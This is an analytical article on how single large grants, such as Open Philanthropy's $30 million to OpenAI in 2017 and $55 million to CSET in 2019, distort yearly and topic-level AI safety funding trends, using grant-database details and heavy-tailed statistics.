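# How single large grants distort topic-level trends in AI safety funding

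## Grant records and how funding trends are read from them

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Charitable foundations fund much of it through grants, and several publish lists of the grants they have awarded. Researchers and donors add up these grants by year to see which lines of work are gaining or losing support. A yearly total can rise or fall mostly because of one large grant, and readers can't tell this from the total alone.

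The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest, puts its AI safety grants in 2025 at about $400 million, compared with $60 million for Longview Philanthropy, the next funder on the list. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation is Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says the organisation worked for most of its history as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, and changed its name partly because it now works with many other donors. Open Philanthropy kept one central grants database, while Coefficient Giving has a separate list for each of its funds. Analysts who chart its AI grants over several years have had the central database to work from, so this section describes that database and refers to the organisation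 as Open Philanthropy.

### What a grant database contains

Open Philanthropy offered its grants database as a CSV file. The copy in DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants* has five columns: grant title, organisation, focus area, amount and date. One row lists a grant of $2,652,500 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. The grant is titled "Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)", its focus area is "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", and it is dated February 2019. General support is money that an organisation may spend on any of its work. The date is the month of the award, and the organisation spends the money later, often over several years.

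The download has no column for the grant term, the period that the money should cover. The MIRI grant's two-year term appears only in the description on the grant's own web page, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. Similarly, the schedule for the $30 million that OpenAI received in March 2017, $10 million a year for three years, appears only in the text of Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). A funder could easily include a column for the term. Surdna Foundation's *Grants Database*, which covers grants in unrelated fields, has a Duration column with entries such as 12, 24 and 36 months. An analyst using Open Philanthropy's records has to open each grant's page and copy out the term. Even that may not work for recent grants, because Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* dates the organisation's page-by-page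 summaries to the period from 2012 through mid-2025.

The records also have no column for the research topic, and the focus area is far too broad to serve as one. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* covers technical, strategic and policy work, plus efforts to bring more people into the field, and a single call for proposals under that heading spans 21 research areas. In Open Philanthropy's table of AI grants, an initiative on export controls for AI chips has the same label as a bootcamp on red-teaming (attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses).

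### Which grants enter the database, and when

Open Philanthropy published almost all of its grants. Its *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* lists the main reasons for leaving one out. Some grantees live under governments that have targeted people who run charitable projects. Others work on contentious political issues, where publicity could help their opponents prepare, and some ask for privacy. The funder also published contracts, but only when their purpose resembled that of a grant. Coefficient Giving's current rules are much the same, with the "vast majority" of grants listed.

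The total value of the missing grants is unknown. The $400 million in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* comes from the public lists of two of Coefficient Giving's funds, and the digest's author admits to not knowing the total for non-public AI safety grants. The gaps are probably also uneven across topics. Worry about political opponents applies far more to lobbying and policy work than to, say, a university mathematics group, so a funding series for policy probably understates the actual amount by more.

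Grants also appear in the records late. Coefficient Giving typically posts them within a few months and sometimes waits for the grantee to announce the grant first. Open Philanthropy also cited a backlog. Any download of the data will therefore tend to understate funding in its last few months, and a chart that ends in the current year may show a drop that disappears once later entries are added.

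Older figures can change as well. In November 2019, Open Philanthropy added money to its February 2019 grant to MIRI and raised the amount on the grant's page without changing the award date. It made a similar revision in May 2025 to a grant for the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a training programme, according to its entry for that grant. Two analysts who download the list a year apart may therefore get different totals for the same past year, even if neither made a mistake.

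A row does not always correspond to one grant. Open Philanthropy's *AI Funding for Individuals Work and Study Support* is a single $113,372 entry covering several people. Open Philanthropy also listed two rows for the Centre for the Governance of AI with the same title in November 2024, one for $400,000 and one for $600,000. Removing apparent duplicates by title would lose one of them. If the amounts are right, the mismatch between rows and grants affects grant counts much more than dollar totals.

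### How analysts build a topic series

A topic series is the set of yearly funding figures for one research topic. To build one, an analyst downloads the list, filters it for AI grants, assigns each grant to a topic (topic coding) and adds up the amounts by year. The usual sum is the award-date total, which counts every grant in full in the year it was awarded, whatever its length. A spreadsheet gives this total by default because the date column holds only award dates.

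*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, published on the discussion site LessWrong in 2024, is a typical case, though unusually open about its method. Its author filtered the download for "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", separated out policy grants, and sorted the rest by research agenda, such as evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do), interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) and field building, with "Multiple" and "Other" for grants that did not fit. The author coded most grants from the name alone, in a few hours, and warned that there were "definitely errors" in the result. By this count, technical funding outside evaluations fell 82.6 percent, from $62.1 million in 2022 to a projected $10.8 million in 2024.

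A grant's topic can be coded tolerably well from a title like "Research on Adversarial Examples", but the title of a general support grant names no topic, so the coder has to rely on what the organisation is known for.

A filter for AI grants can miss relevant ones before any coding starts. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an Effective Altruism Forum study of 107 grants, found only three grants with the AI focus area in the downloaded file and had to take the labels from the website. Some AI safety work is also listed under other headings. Open Philanthropy put the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which trains engineers for technical alignment jobs, under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", so a filter for the AI label drops it.

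### Why people read the totals as a sign of favour

People analyze grant records because money seems to show what a funder believes. A foundation can praise a dozen research agendas without spending anything, but it has to choose among them when it awards grants. The 2024 analysis used its dollar figures to criticize the fact that very few grants went directly to making AI systems aligned or controllable. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* projected future giving by extending a straight line through the yearly totals for 2015 to 2021.

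There is some basis for reading a funder's views from the size of its grants. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* says that the funder gave MIRI only $500,000 in 2016, in part because a large grant might have signalled more endorsement than it intended. But funding totals also depend on other things. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmaking staff had limited the organisation's giving in his area, and that when his team looked for missed opportunities it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. A low total in such a period is therefore weak evidence that the funder had lost interest in the topic, and would be even if every dollar were recorded in the right year and under the right topic, which is usually not the case.

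### How one large grant distorts a series

The table shows an invented topic with very steady support. Every year a funder makes ten one-year grants of $0.2 million each for work on the topic. It also awards one large organisation in the field a three-year grant of $6 million in year 1, and renews it on the same terms in year 4. The spread total in the last line divides each grant over the years of its term.

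| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten small grants | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Large grant, all in the award year | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| **Award-date total** | **8** | **2** | **2** | **8** |
| Large grant, divided over its term | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Spread total** | **4** | **4** | **4** | **4** |

The same eleven grantees had the same amount of money to spend in each of the four years, but the totals by award date fall by 75 percent after year 1, stay low through year 3 and quadruple in year 4. Someone relying on those totals would report a funding crisis in year 3 and a boom in year 4.

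This is an error of timing, because the award-date total counts three years of support in one. It can even make an increase in support look like a decrease. Suppose the funder doubles its small grants in year 2, from ten to twenty. The award-date total still halves, from $8 million to $4 million, while the spread total rises from $4 million to $6 million.

The four-year totals also differ, $20 million against $16 million, because the larger one includes $4 million of the renewal that is for work in years 5 and 6.

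Even when a large grant is spread over its term, it can dominate a topic's total. In year 1 the large grant is one of eleven awards but 75 percent of the money, as much as thirty of the small ones. Divided over its term, it still makes up half of each year's total. If the funder declines to renew it in year 4, the spread total falls from $4 million to $2 million. The topic has lost half its money, but because of one decision about one organisation. The funder may have disliked the management, or the organisation may have found another donor, while the ten other grantees carried on as before. A reader who takes the halved total as a verdict on the research idea is counting one funder's decision as dozens of separate judgements.

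The trend also depends on how coders assign grants to topics. Suppose the $6 million is general support for an organisation that splits its work evenly between this topic and another. A coder who assigns it all to the topic gets yearly totals of 8, 2, 2, 8 (in $ million). One who puts it under "Multiple" gets 2, 2, 2, 2, and one who splits it evenly gets 5, 2, 2, 5. All three choices are defensible, and the grant's title cannot show which is right. Mistakes on small grants distort the trend far less. Misplacing four of the forty small grants shifts $0.8 million over the four years, whereas misplacing the large organisation shifts $12 million. Real grants can be just as hard to place. Open Philanthropy once gave the RAND Corporation, a research institute, $5 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny, who divided it among several initiatives.

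The funder's own labels can have the same effect on a total for AI safety as a whole. Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, a parallel list with much the same fields, opens with twenty grants from June 2025. Thirteen of them have the label "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and total $29.2 million. Three more also fund AI safety work but have the label "Global Catastrophic Risks". One is for AI safety bootcamps, another is for AI safety management consulting, and the third is $25.6 million in general support for BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation. An analyst who filters by the AI label leaves out $26.8 million, nearly half of the sixteen grants' total, and almost all of that is the BlueDot grant.

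## Why a few grants decide the total: the mathematics of unequal amounts

The large grant in the invented example came every third year. Real grants arrive irregularly and range from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions, so yearly totals vary even when a funder's view of the field stays the same. A simple probability model gives the size of this variation. A rise or fall has to be larger than that to be good evidence that the funder's view has changed.

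### The variance of a yearly total

Suppose a funder makes N grants in a year, where N follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. The Poisson distribution is the standard model for the number of events that occur when they happen independently and at a steady average rate. Each grant's size, X, is drawn at random from the same distribution, independently of the other sizes and of N. The year's total, S, is the sum of the N amounts.

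The mean of S is λE[X], the average number of grants times the average size. Its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) has two parts, which Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, a textbook, give as

Var(S) = E[N] × Var(X) + (E[X])² × Var(N)

The first part arises because grant sizes vary and the second because the number of grants varies. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, so E[N] and Var(N) are both λ, and the formula shortens to

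Var(S) = λ(Var(X) + (E[X])²) = λE[X²]

The variance depends on the sum of the squared grant sizes, so large grants affect it far more than they affect the total. A $10 million grant adds as much to the total as 100 grants of $100,000, but as much to the sum of squares as 10,000 of them.

For reading a chart, the useful quantity is the relative noise, the standard deviation of the total (the square root of its variance) divided by its mean. Let c be the standard deviation of grant size divided by the mean grant size. Then

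relative noise = √(λE[X²]) / (λE[X]) = √((1 + c²)/λ)

If all grants are the same size, c is 0, and 100 grants a year give noise of 10 percent. If c is 3, 100 grants a year give noise of 32 percent, as much as ten equal grants.

### Lognormal grant sizes

The formula needs a value for c, which depends on how grant sizes vary. A common model for amounts of money is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the amount follows a normal bell curve. Its spread depends on σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. In a lognormal distribution, 68 percent of values lie between the median divided by exp(σ) and the median multiplied by exp(σ) (Romeo, Da Costa and Bardou, *Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables*). With σ = 1.5 and a median grant of $300,000, that range runs from about $67,000 to $1.3 million, and the mean is about $920,000. The lognormal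 is at least a tolerable fit here, since the 107 grants in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* were compatible with it and clearly not with a normal distribution.

For a lognormal, 1 + c² equals exp(σ²), so the relative noise is exp(σ²/2)/√λ. The ratio of the mean grant to the median grant is also exp(σ²/2), so an analyst can estimate the noise by dividing that ratio by the square root of the number of grants.

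At σ = 1.5, the mean is 3.08 times the median. In Open Philanthropy's AI grants for 2022, the mean was about five times the median, which implies a σ near 1.8.

| Grant sizes | Noise, 100 grants a year | Noise, 10 grants a year | Number of equal grants as noisy as the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 10% | 32% | 100 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.5 | 31% | 97% | 10.5 |
| Lognormal, σ near 1.8 | 50% | 158% | 4 |

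The last column is λ/(1 + c²). Particle physicists, who often add up events of unequal weight, call this kind of figure the effective number of events. According to *Analysis of distorted measurements* (2016), a weighted sum has roughly the statistical significance of that many unweighted events. If grants vary in size as much as they did in 2022, the total of 100 grants is about as steady as the total of four equal grants.

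The same problem arises in economics. Xavier Gabaix pointed out that a country's firms are far too unequal in size for good and bad luck at individual firms to largely cancel out in national output. *Economic Networks* (2022) sets out this argument. It measures the inequality with the Herfindahl index, the sum of all firms' squared shares, and concludes that firm-level shocks are enough to explain the swings in output. For a list of grants, the effective number is one divided by the Herfindahl index.

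The noise is also lopsided. The most likely total of ten grants with σ = 1.5 is only about 40 percent of the long-run average, according to approximations from Romeo and colleagues. A small topic's total is therefore below its average in most years and occasionally far above it. A chart that begins in one of those peak years will almost certainly show a decline.

### Why topics are noisier than the field

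Suppose a field has 100 grants a year, with a mean grant of $1 million and σ = 1.5. Its yearly total averages $100 million, with noise of 31 percent. If ten equal topics share the grants, each topic's average total is a tenth of the field's, but its standard deviation falls only by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The relative noise therefore rises by the same factor, to 97 percent.

About 1.1 percent of grants in this field exceed $10 million, so roughly one such grant arrives each year, and at least one arrives in two years out of three. A $10 million grant raises the field's annual total by 10 percent, but it equals the average annual funding of the topic that receives it. The next year's large grant will probably go to a different topic, and a chart by topic will then make the first topic look as if it is falling out of favour and the second as if it is growing rapidly.

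Comparing two years adds noise, because both totals vary. The difference between two independent years has a standard deviation √2 times that of one year, which is 44 percent of the average annual total for the field and 138 percent for a topic. An analyst would have to pool ten years of a topic's grants to get a total as steady as one year of the field's.

Real topics differ in size, and the small ones are the noisiest. With four grants a year and the same σ, the noise is 154 percent. Dividing grants into finer topics therefore makes each series harder to interpret, even if every grant is in the right category.

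### The single big jump

An unusually high total can come from many grants that were each somewhat larger than usual, or from one enormous grant. If grant amounts follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few very large values make up much of the sum, one enormous grant is much more likely to be the cause.

Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, illustrates the difference with a class of 50 students. If their heights add up to 300 feet, many of them are probably a little taller than average. If their Instagram followers add up to 1,025,000, one student is probably a celebrity with about a million. Gómez-Liévano, Vysotsky and Lobo (2018), in *The Urban Wage Premium*, explain why. An unusually large total can come from many mildly unlikely values occurring together, or from one very unlikely value that could belong to any of the 50 students. With a light tail,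 as for heights, a single value that extreme is so improbable that many slightly high values are the more likely cause. With a heavy tail, as for followers, the single extreme value is more likely.

Nair and colleagues state the result precisely. For n independent draws from nearly any common heavy-tailed distribution, including the lognormal, the probability that the largest exceeds a threshold t, divided by the probability that the sum does, approaches 1 as t grows. One of the textbook's examples is earthquake deaths. About 320,600 people died in earthquakes in 2010, almost 99 percent of them in a single earthquake in Haiti. In 2011, about 22,100 people died, 95 percent of them in the Tōhoku earthquake in Japan.

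The theorem also covers a random number of terms, so it applies to the model above. The probability of a very high total is close to λ times the probability that a single grant is that large. Consider one of the ten topics, with ten grants a year averaging $1 million each. For its total to exceed $50 million, one grant has to supply roughly $40 million, since the others will add about $10 million. Each grant has about a 0.07 percent chance of being that large, so with ten grants a year the chance is about 0.7 percent, or one year in 150. Under a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, such a year would be expected once in 50,000.

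This result applies to extreme totals. A year that is 30 percent above average may well contain several fairly large grants and no giant. In an ordinary year, whether one grant outweighs all the others combined depends on how many grants there are. By a rule of thumb in Gómez-Liévano and colleagues, the largest grant is comparable to the whole total when there are fewer than exp(σ²/2) grants. That threshold is about three grants at σ = 1.5 and five at σ = 1.8, so only the smallest topics fall below it.

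Gómez-Liévano and colleagues simulated cities in which every worker's productivity was drawn from the same lognormal distribution. When σ was large enough, bigger cities still appeared to have more productive workers, because a larger sample has more chances to include an extreme value. Similarly, a topic that grows from two grants a year to five may appear to attract larger grants on average, even though the funder is choosing sizes as before.

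### The largest-grant share

The simplest check on a period's total is the largest-grant share, which is the largest grant divided by that total. It equals the fraction of the total that would disappear if that grant had gone elsewhere or come a year later.

The largest grant's share of the total also gives a quick estimate of the noise. *Analysis of distorted measurements* estimates the variance of a weighted sum by adding up the squares of the observed weights, and the same method works for grant amounts. If the largest grant has share p, the sum of squares is at least the square of that grant and at most that grant times the total, so the estimated relative noise lies between p and √p. If a topic's largest grant is 40 percent of its total, the estimated noise is between 40 and 63 percent, regardless of the sizes of the other grants. In year 1 of the invented example, the share was 75 percent,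 which gives a range of 75 to 87 percent, and the full calculation gives 75 percent.

The largest grant can make up a high share of a topic's total without anything unusual having happened. With σ = 1.5, its share is typically a little over 40 percent when there are ten grants and about 15 percent when there are 100. Under the model, a 40 percent share is therefore normal in a small topic even if the funder has no favourites, but it is still a good reason to distrust the trend.

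A low largest-grant share in one year is weak evidence that funding will be stable. In year 2 of the example, the funder made ten equal grants, so the largest-grant share was 10 percent and the estimated noise was 32 percent, but two years later the total quadrupled. Estimates from years without large grants are too low because those grants cause most of the variance, so the share should be calculated over as long a period as the records allow.

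Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, use a running version of the same ratio. They add observations one at a time and, after each, divide the largest so far by the sum so far. If the distribution has a finite mean, the ratio approaches zero as the data accumulate. In their 72 epidemics, going back to 429 BC, it did not approach zero, which suggested a tail so heavy that the mean death toll would be infinite. They warn that this is misleading, because no epidemic can kill more people than exist. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, disputed their reading of the data.

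The same caution applies to grants. A funder has finite money, so the average grant is finite too, and the running ratio would eventually fall if the funder kept making grants in the same way. In practice, the speed of the fall matters. In the invented example, the ratio is 75 percent after year 1, then 60, 50 and 30 percent, so one grant still supplies almost a third of the money after four years and 42 grants. Topic series in AI safety rarely cover more than about ten years, so it helps readers little that the average would eventually become steady.

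### How real grantmaking departs from the model

The weakest part of the model is the assumption that grants are independent. Funders plan their spending, renew grants on a schedule and weigh applicants against each other. Some of these practices increase the noise and others reduce it.

The Poisson assumption matters little. If the funder made exactly 100 grants every year, the noise at σ = 1.5 would fall only from 31 to 29 percent, because nearly all of it comes from variation in grant sizes. Grants that arrive in batches, for example after a call for proposals, increase the noise. If batches made the variance of the yearly grant count five times its mean, the noise would be 37 percent.

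Budgets reduce noise mainly in the field's total funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs grant rounds with money from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, estimated in advance that its 2026 round would distribute $20 million to $40 million. Under this kind of limit, a large grant has to displace others. Suppose a funder has exactly $100 million a year and normally gives each of ten topics $10 million. It then makes a $20 million grant in one topic and cuts all its other grants by a fifth to pay for it. That topic receives $28 million and the other nine receive $8 million each. The field total stays the same, but one topic's funding nearly triples and the other nine lose 20 percent. Without the budget, the topic would have received $30 million and the others $10 million each. The budget makes the typical deviation across the ten topics (the root mean square) only 5 percent smaller,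 and it causes nine declines that have nothing to do with the merits of those topics.

A separate budget for each topic would steady the topic series much more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund sets budgets by track, but its tracks are not research topics. The budget ranges are also wide. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* gives $10 million to $20 million for the main track, and a total that can double within its budget can still vary a lot by chance.

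Suppose a $6 million grant is renewed exactly every third year instead of arriving at random, once in three years on average. The fixed schedule cuts the variance that the grant adds to yearly totals by a third and makes its contribution to any three consecutive years constant. But the typical change from one year to the next is the same in both cases, about $4.9 million. If several large renewals fall due in the same year, the noise increases.

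Over longer periods, renewals make a topic's total depend more on a few organisations. *Big jump principle for heavy-tailed random walks with correlated increments* (2021) extends the single-big-jump result to sums whose terms influence later ones. An extreme sum then comes from the big jump and the increments that follow it. A large first grant often works similarly, since it lets an organisation grow to a size that only further large grants can sustain. Totals over a decade are therefore noisier than a model of independent grants implies. An analyst can account for this by adding up all grants to the same organisation before calculating the largest share. Over the four years of the invented example, this raises the largest share from 30 to 60 percent.

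Some influences affect all of a funder's grants at once, such as a fall in the donor's wealth or the shortage of grantmaking staff that Favaloro described at Open Philanthropy. These add noise that does not average out, even over many grants. If such an influence moved all grant sizes up or down together, with a standard deviation of 20 percent, the noise would rise from 31 to 37 percent for the field and from 97 to 101 percent for a topic with ten grants a year.

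## The largest single grants: OpenAI in 2017, CSET in 2019 and Resolution in 2026

Four grants to two organisations made up about 61 percent of the money that Open Philanthropy awarded in its AI focus area from 2015 through 2021. OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab, received $30 million in 2017. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, received $55 million in 2019 and another $46.9 million in two grants in 2021. In 2026 the funder, by then called Coefficient Giving, awarded Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, $160 million, more than the four earlier grants combined.

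### Award-date totals since 2015

The yearly figures come from several sources with somewhat different definitions. For 2015 to 2021, the starting point is the straight line through the yearly totals in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*. It rises by $9.34 million a year and leads to a forecast of $105 million for 2025. Taking out the 1.75 percent annual inflation in that forecast leaves $96.3 million in 2020 dollars. A least-squares line always passes through the average of the data at the average year, here 2018, so the average yearly total was

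96.3 − 7 × 9.34 = $30.9 million

and the seven years together come to about $216 million.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of funders last updated in January 2025, puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants at about $336 million in all. Adding $72.3 million for 2022 and $46 million for 2023 to the $216 million gives $334 million, which is close to the survey's total if that total stops at the end of 2023.

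OpenAI and CSET received $132 million of the $216 million. The survey also mentions a five-year, $11 million grant in 2021 to CHAI, an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. That leaves about $73 million for everything else, an average of $10.4 million a year. The table uses this average for every year through 2021, so its totals for those years are estimates. They are probably too high for 2015 and 2016, when the programme was new, and too low for 2021.

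| Year | Award-date total ($ million) | Largest grant ($ million) | Largest-grant share | Total without it ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 and 2016 | about 10 each | – | – | – |
| 2017 | about 40 | OpenAI, 30 | 74% | about 10 |
| 2018 | about 10 | – | – | – |
| 2019 | about 65 | CSET, 55 | 84% | about 10 |
| 2020 | about 10 | – | – | – |
| 2021 | about 68 | CSET, 38.9 | 57% | about 29 |
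| 2022 | 72.3 | MIT, 13.3 | 18% | 59.0 |
| 2023 | 46 | Epoch AI, at least 6.9 | at least 15% | at most 39.1 |
| 2024 | 168 | – | – | – |
| 2025 | 351 | Redwood Research, at least 36 | at least 10% | at most 315 |
| 2026 (forecast) | over 1,000 | Resolution, 160 | under 16% | over 840 |

The 2022 total is the sum of the 47 database rows labeled AI. The largest row that year is $14.5 million, but Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* describes it as a combined total for several projects. The largest single grant was therefore probably the $13.3 million for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's research on AI trends. Counting the combined row as one grant would raise the largest grant's share of the 2022 total only from 18 to 20 percent.

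The 2023 total comes from the survey, which leaves out Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, to avoid counting the same money twice. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, received the largest of the survey's example grants for 2023.

The funder, Coefficient Giving, reports the figures from 2024 on in its 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, as combined totals for "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding". Open Philanthropy used to put some of its field building under another label, so part of the jump from $46 million to $168 million is probably a change in what the total includes. The $351 million for 2025 is lower than the $400 million in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which covers two whole funds. The Redwood grant appears in an interview by Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion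 philanthropy boom*, and there may have been a larger grant in 2025. The 2026 row is incomplete because it uses what the funder was on track to commit by the end of the year.

The survey attributes the large swings in Open Philanthropy's yearly totals to multi-year grants. This is clearly right for 2017 to 2021, because without the OpenAI and CSET grants no year's total would be far above the others, except perhaps 2021's. But multi-year grants don't explain the fall from 2022 to 2023. With the largest grant removed from each year, the total still drops by at least a third, from $59 million to $39 million or less, which means many other grants must have been smaller or missing in 2023.

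### What the OpenAI grant was for

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed giving $30 million in general support, with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joining OpenAI's board. He and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more alignment research and for analysis of future policy problems.

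Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the grant's main benefits to "stem from our partnership with OpenAI, rather than simply from contributing funding". It thought general support for OpenAI would probably do some good by itself, but the case for the grant depended on the chance to influence how the lab approached safety. It also noted that most of OpenAI's work at the time aimed to advance the state of the art in AI.

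Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for making its grant to OpenAI so much larger than its other AI grants. It was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It thought that if AI with an enormous impact on society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would quite likely have far more influence on the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also found it very hard to plan ten or more years ahead, and thought a close relationship with a leading lab would be useful in many possible futures. And because OpenAI had plenty of other money, the grant would not make it too dependent on one funder, which was a worry with other grantees in the field.

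These are reasons for backing an organisation, and they have little to do with any research topic. Open Philanthropy argued that working closely with OpenAI was more likely to have the impact it wanted than "supporting any particular line of research". The 2017 total therefore doesn't reflect a judgement by the funder in favour of technical safety research or governance research.

The grant was also very large for the field at the time. The survey cites a Centre for Effective Altruism estimate that the whole field spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017. That figure can't include the OpenAI grant, because one year's instalment was $10 million. If OpenAI counts as AI safety, the field spent more than twice the estimate that year.

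### The 2017 peak and the 2018 fall

In the award-date series, the OpenAI grant adds $30 million to 2017 and nothing to 2018, so the total could rise in 2018 only if other grants grew by more than $30 million. To isolate the OpenAI grant's effect, the next table assumes $10 million of other grants in 2017, close to the average found above, and shows 2018 with those other grants either unchanged or halved.

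| How the OpenAI grant enters the series | 2017 ($ million) | 2018 if other grants stay the same | 2018 if other grants halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full in 2017 | 40 | 10 (−75%) | 5 (−88%) |
| At $10 million a year | 20 | 20 (no change) | 15 (−25%) |
| Removed | 10 | 10 (no change) | 5 (−50%) |

When the grant is counted in full at its award date, the series falls by 75 percent if other grantees' funding stayed the same and by 88 percent if it halved. These two falls look much the same on a chart, so the award-date total is almost useless for telling whether other grantees' funding fell in 2018, which is usually what readers of such a chart want to know.

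Spreading the grant removes the false collapse, but it also makes a real 50 percent cut to other grantees look like 25 percent. Removing the grant shows that cut correctly but leaves out the $10 million OpenAI had available in 2018. An analyst who cares about both the other grantees and OpenAI's funding should show both lines.

The spread series also drops, but later. The $10 million a year ran for three years, and Open Philanthropy planned a fuller review before deciding whether to renew. Its later list of grants with some connection to AI governance, which runs through 2020, includes no second OpenAI grant. Counted in whole calendar years, the spread total therefore loses $10 million in 2020, which reflects an actual end of support, but only for one lab.

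### Technical safety, governance or neither

An analyst building topic series could reasonably assign the OpenAI grant to any of several topics. OpenAI did technical safety research and, as the survey points out, invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Open Philanthropy also hoped that Karnofsky would get the lab to do more alignment work. But a board seat is a way to influence how a company is run, which is governance in a fairly ordinary sense.

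Open Philanthropy later made its own estimate in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from around the end of 2020. A footnote groups 37 grants by the rough share of each that supported governance work: under 35 percent, 35 to 90 percent, or over 90 percent. The OpenAI grant is in the middle group, which implies that between $10.5 million and $27 million of it supported governance work. Open Philanthropy calls the shares guesses with no official role in budgeting and says it chose the cut-offs for convenience.

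Suppose that the $10 million of other grants in each of 2017 and 2018 was split into $7 million for technical safety and $3 million for governance. This split is invented to show the effect of the coding.

| Where the analyst puts the OpenAI grant | Technical safety, 2017 to 2018 ($ million) | Governance, 2017 to 2018 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | 37 to 7 | 3 to 3 |
| Governance | 7 to 7 | 33 to 3 |
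| Divided by the funder's estimate | between 10 and 26.5, to 7 | between 13.5 and 30, to 3 |
| Neither | 7 to 7 | 3 to 3 |

The same database can therefore show an 81 percent fall in technical safety, a 91 percent fall in governance, or no change in either. Splitting the grant between the two topics according to the funder's estimate produces a fall in both. This split probably overstates technical safety funding, because it counts everything not assigned to governance as safety research, when much of that money paid for general AI research.

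The governance series can be checked against the funder's list, which includes three grants that went almost entirely to governance in 2017 and three in 2018. The number of these grants is not evidence of a collapse, although their amounts may have changed.

"Neither" seems the best category for the OpenAI grant in a topic series, given what the funder wrote about its purpose and what OpenAI mostly did. The grant should still have its own line in the field's total, because leaving it out would hide the largest AI funding decision Open Philanthropy had made up to then. Putting it under "Other" with small miscellaneous grants would only move the peak to a category few people examine.

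### CSET and the peaks in governance

The 2019 CSET grant is much easier to code by topic. Open Philanthropy lists over 90 percent of it under AI governance, although the centre's remit also covers other emerging technologies. The grant's timing is harder to deal with.

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes a first grant of $55 million over five years, awarded in January 2019 to launch the centre. The grant was large partly because a new centre needs a long commitment to get started. Open Philanthropy also considered it the best chance it would have for some time to improve the advice policymakers received on AI. The case for the grant depended heavily on the founding director, Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

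Two more grants for general support followed in 2021. Good Ventures lists $8 million in January with no stated term. Its *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists $38.92 million over three years to augment the original support. By then, Dewey Murdick had succeeded the director on whom the funder's support had first depended. An article on CSET's website puts the August grant at $42 million and says it would sustain the centre through 2025.

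The totals depend on whether the grants are spread according to their stated terms or the centre's own account. In the table below, the middle row divides the two grants with stated terms over whole calendar years, starting in the award year, and counts the $8 million in 2021. The last row divides all the money evenly through 2025.

| CSET grants, $ million | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
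|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By award date | 55 | 0 | 46.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Over the stated terms | 11 | 11 | 32.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evenly through 2025 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 14.6 |

The award-date line shows CSET receiving nothing in five of the seven years, although the centre was running throughout. Spreading the grants over their stated terms removes the gap in 2020 but leaves a peak in 2021, because the new grants overlap with the old one. The stated terms also end while CSET still expected to have money. The line that spreads the money evenly is almost certainly too smooth, since a new think tank normally spends less in its first year than in its third. CSET's spending from these grants probably rose gradually, which none of the three lines shows.

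Governance funding, counted by award date, almost certainly fell steeply from 2019 to 2020, even though the number of grants on the funder's list that went almost entirely to governance rose from one to 14. The single 2019 grant was the one to CSET. To match it, the 14 grants in 2020 would have had to average $3.9 million each, but the median Open Philanthropy AI safety grant in the survey is $257,000 and the mean is $1.67 million.

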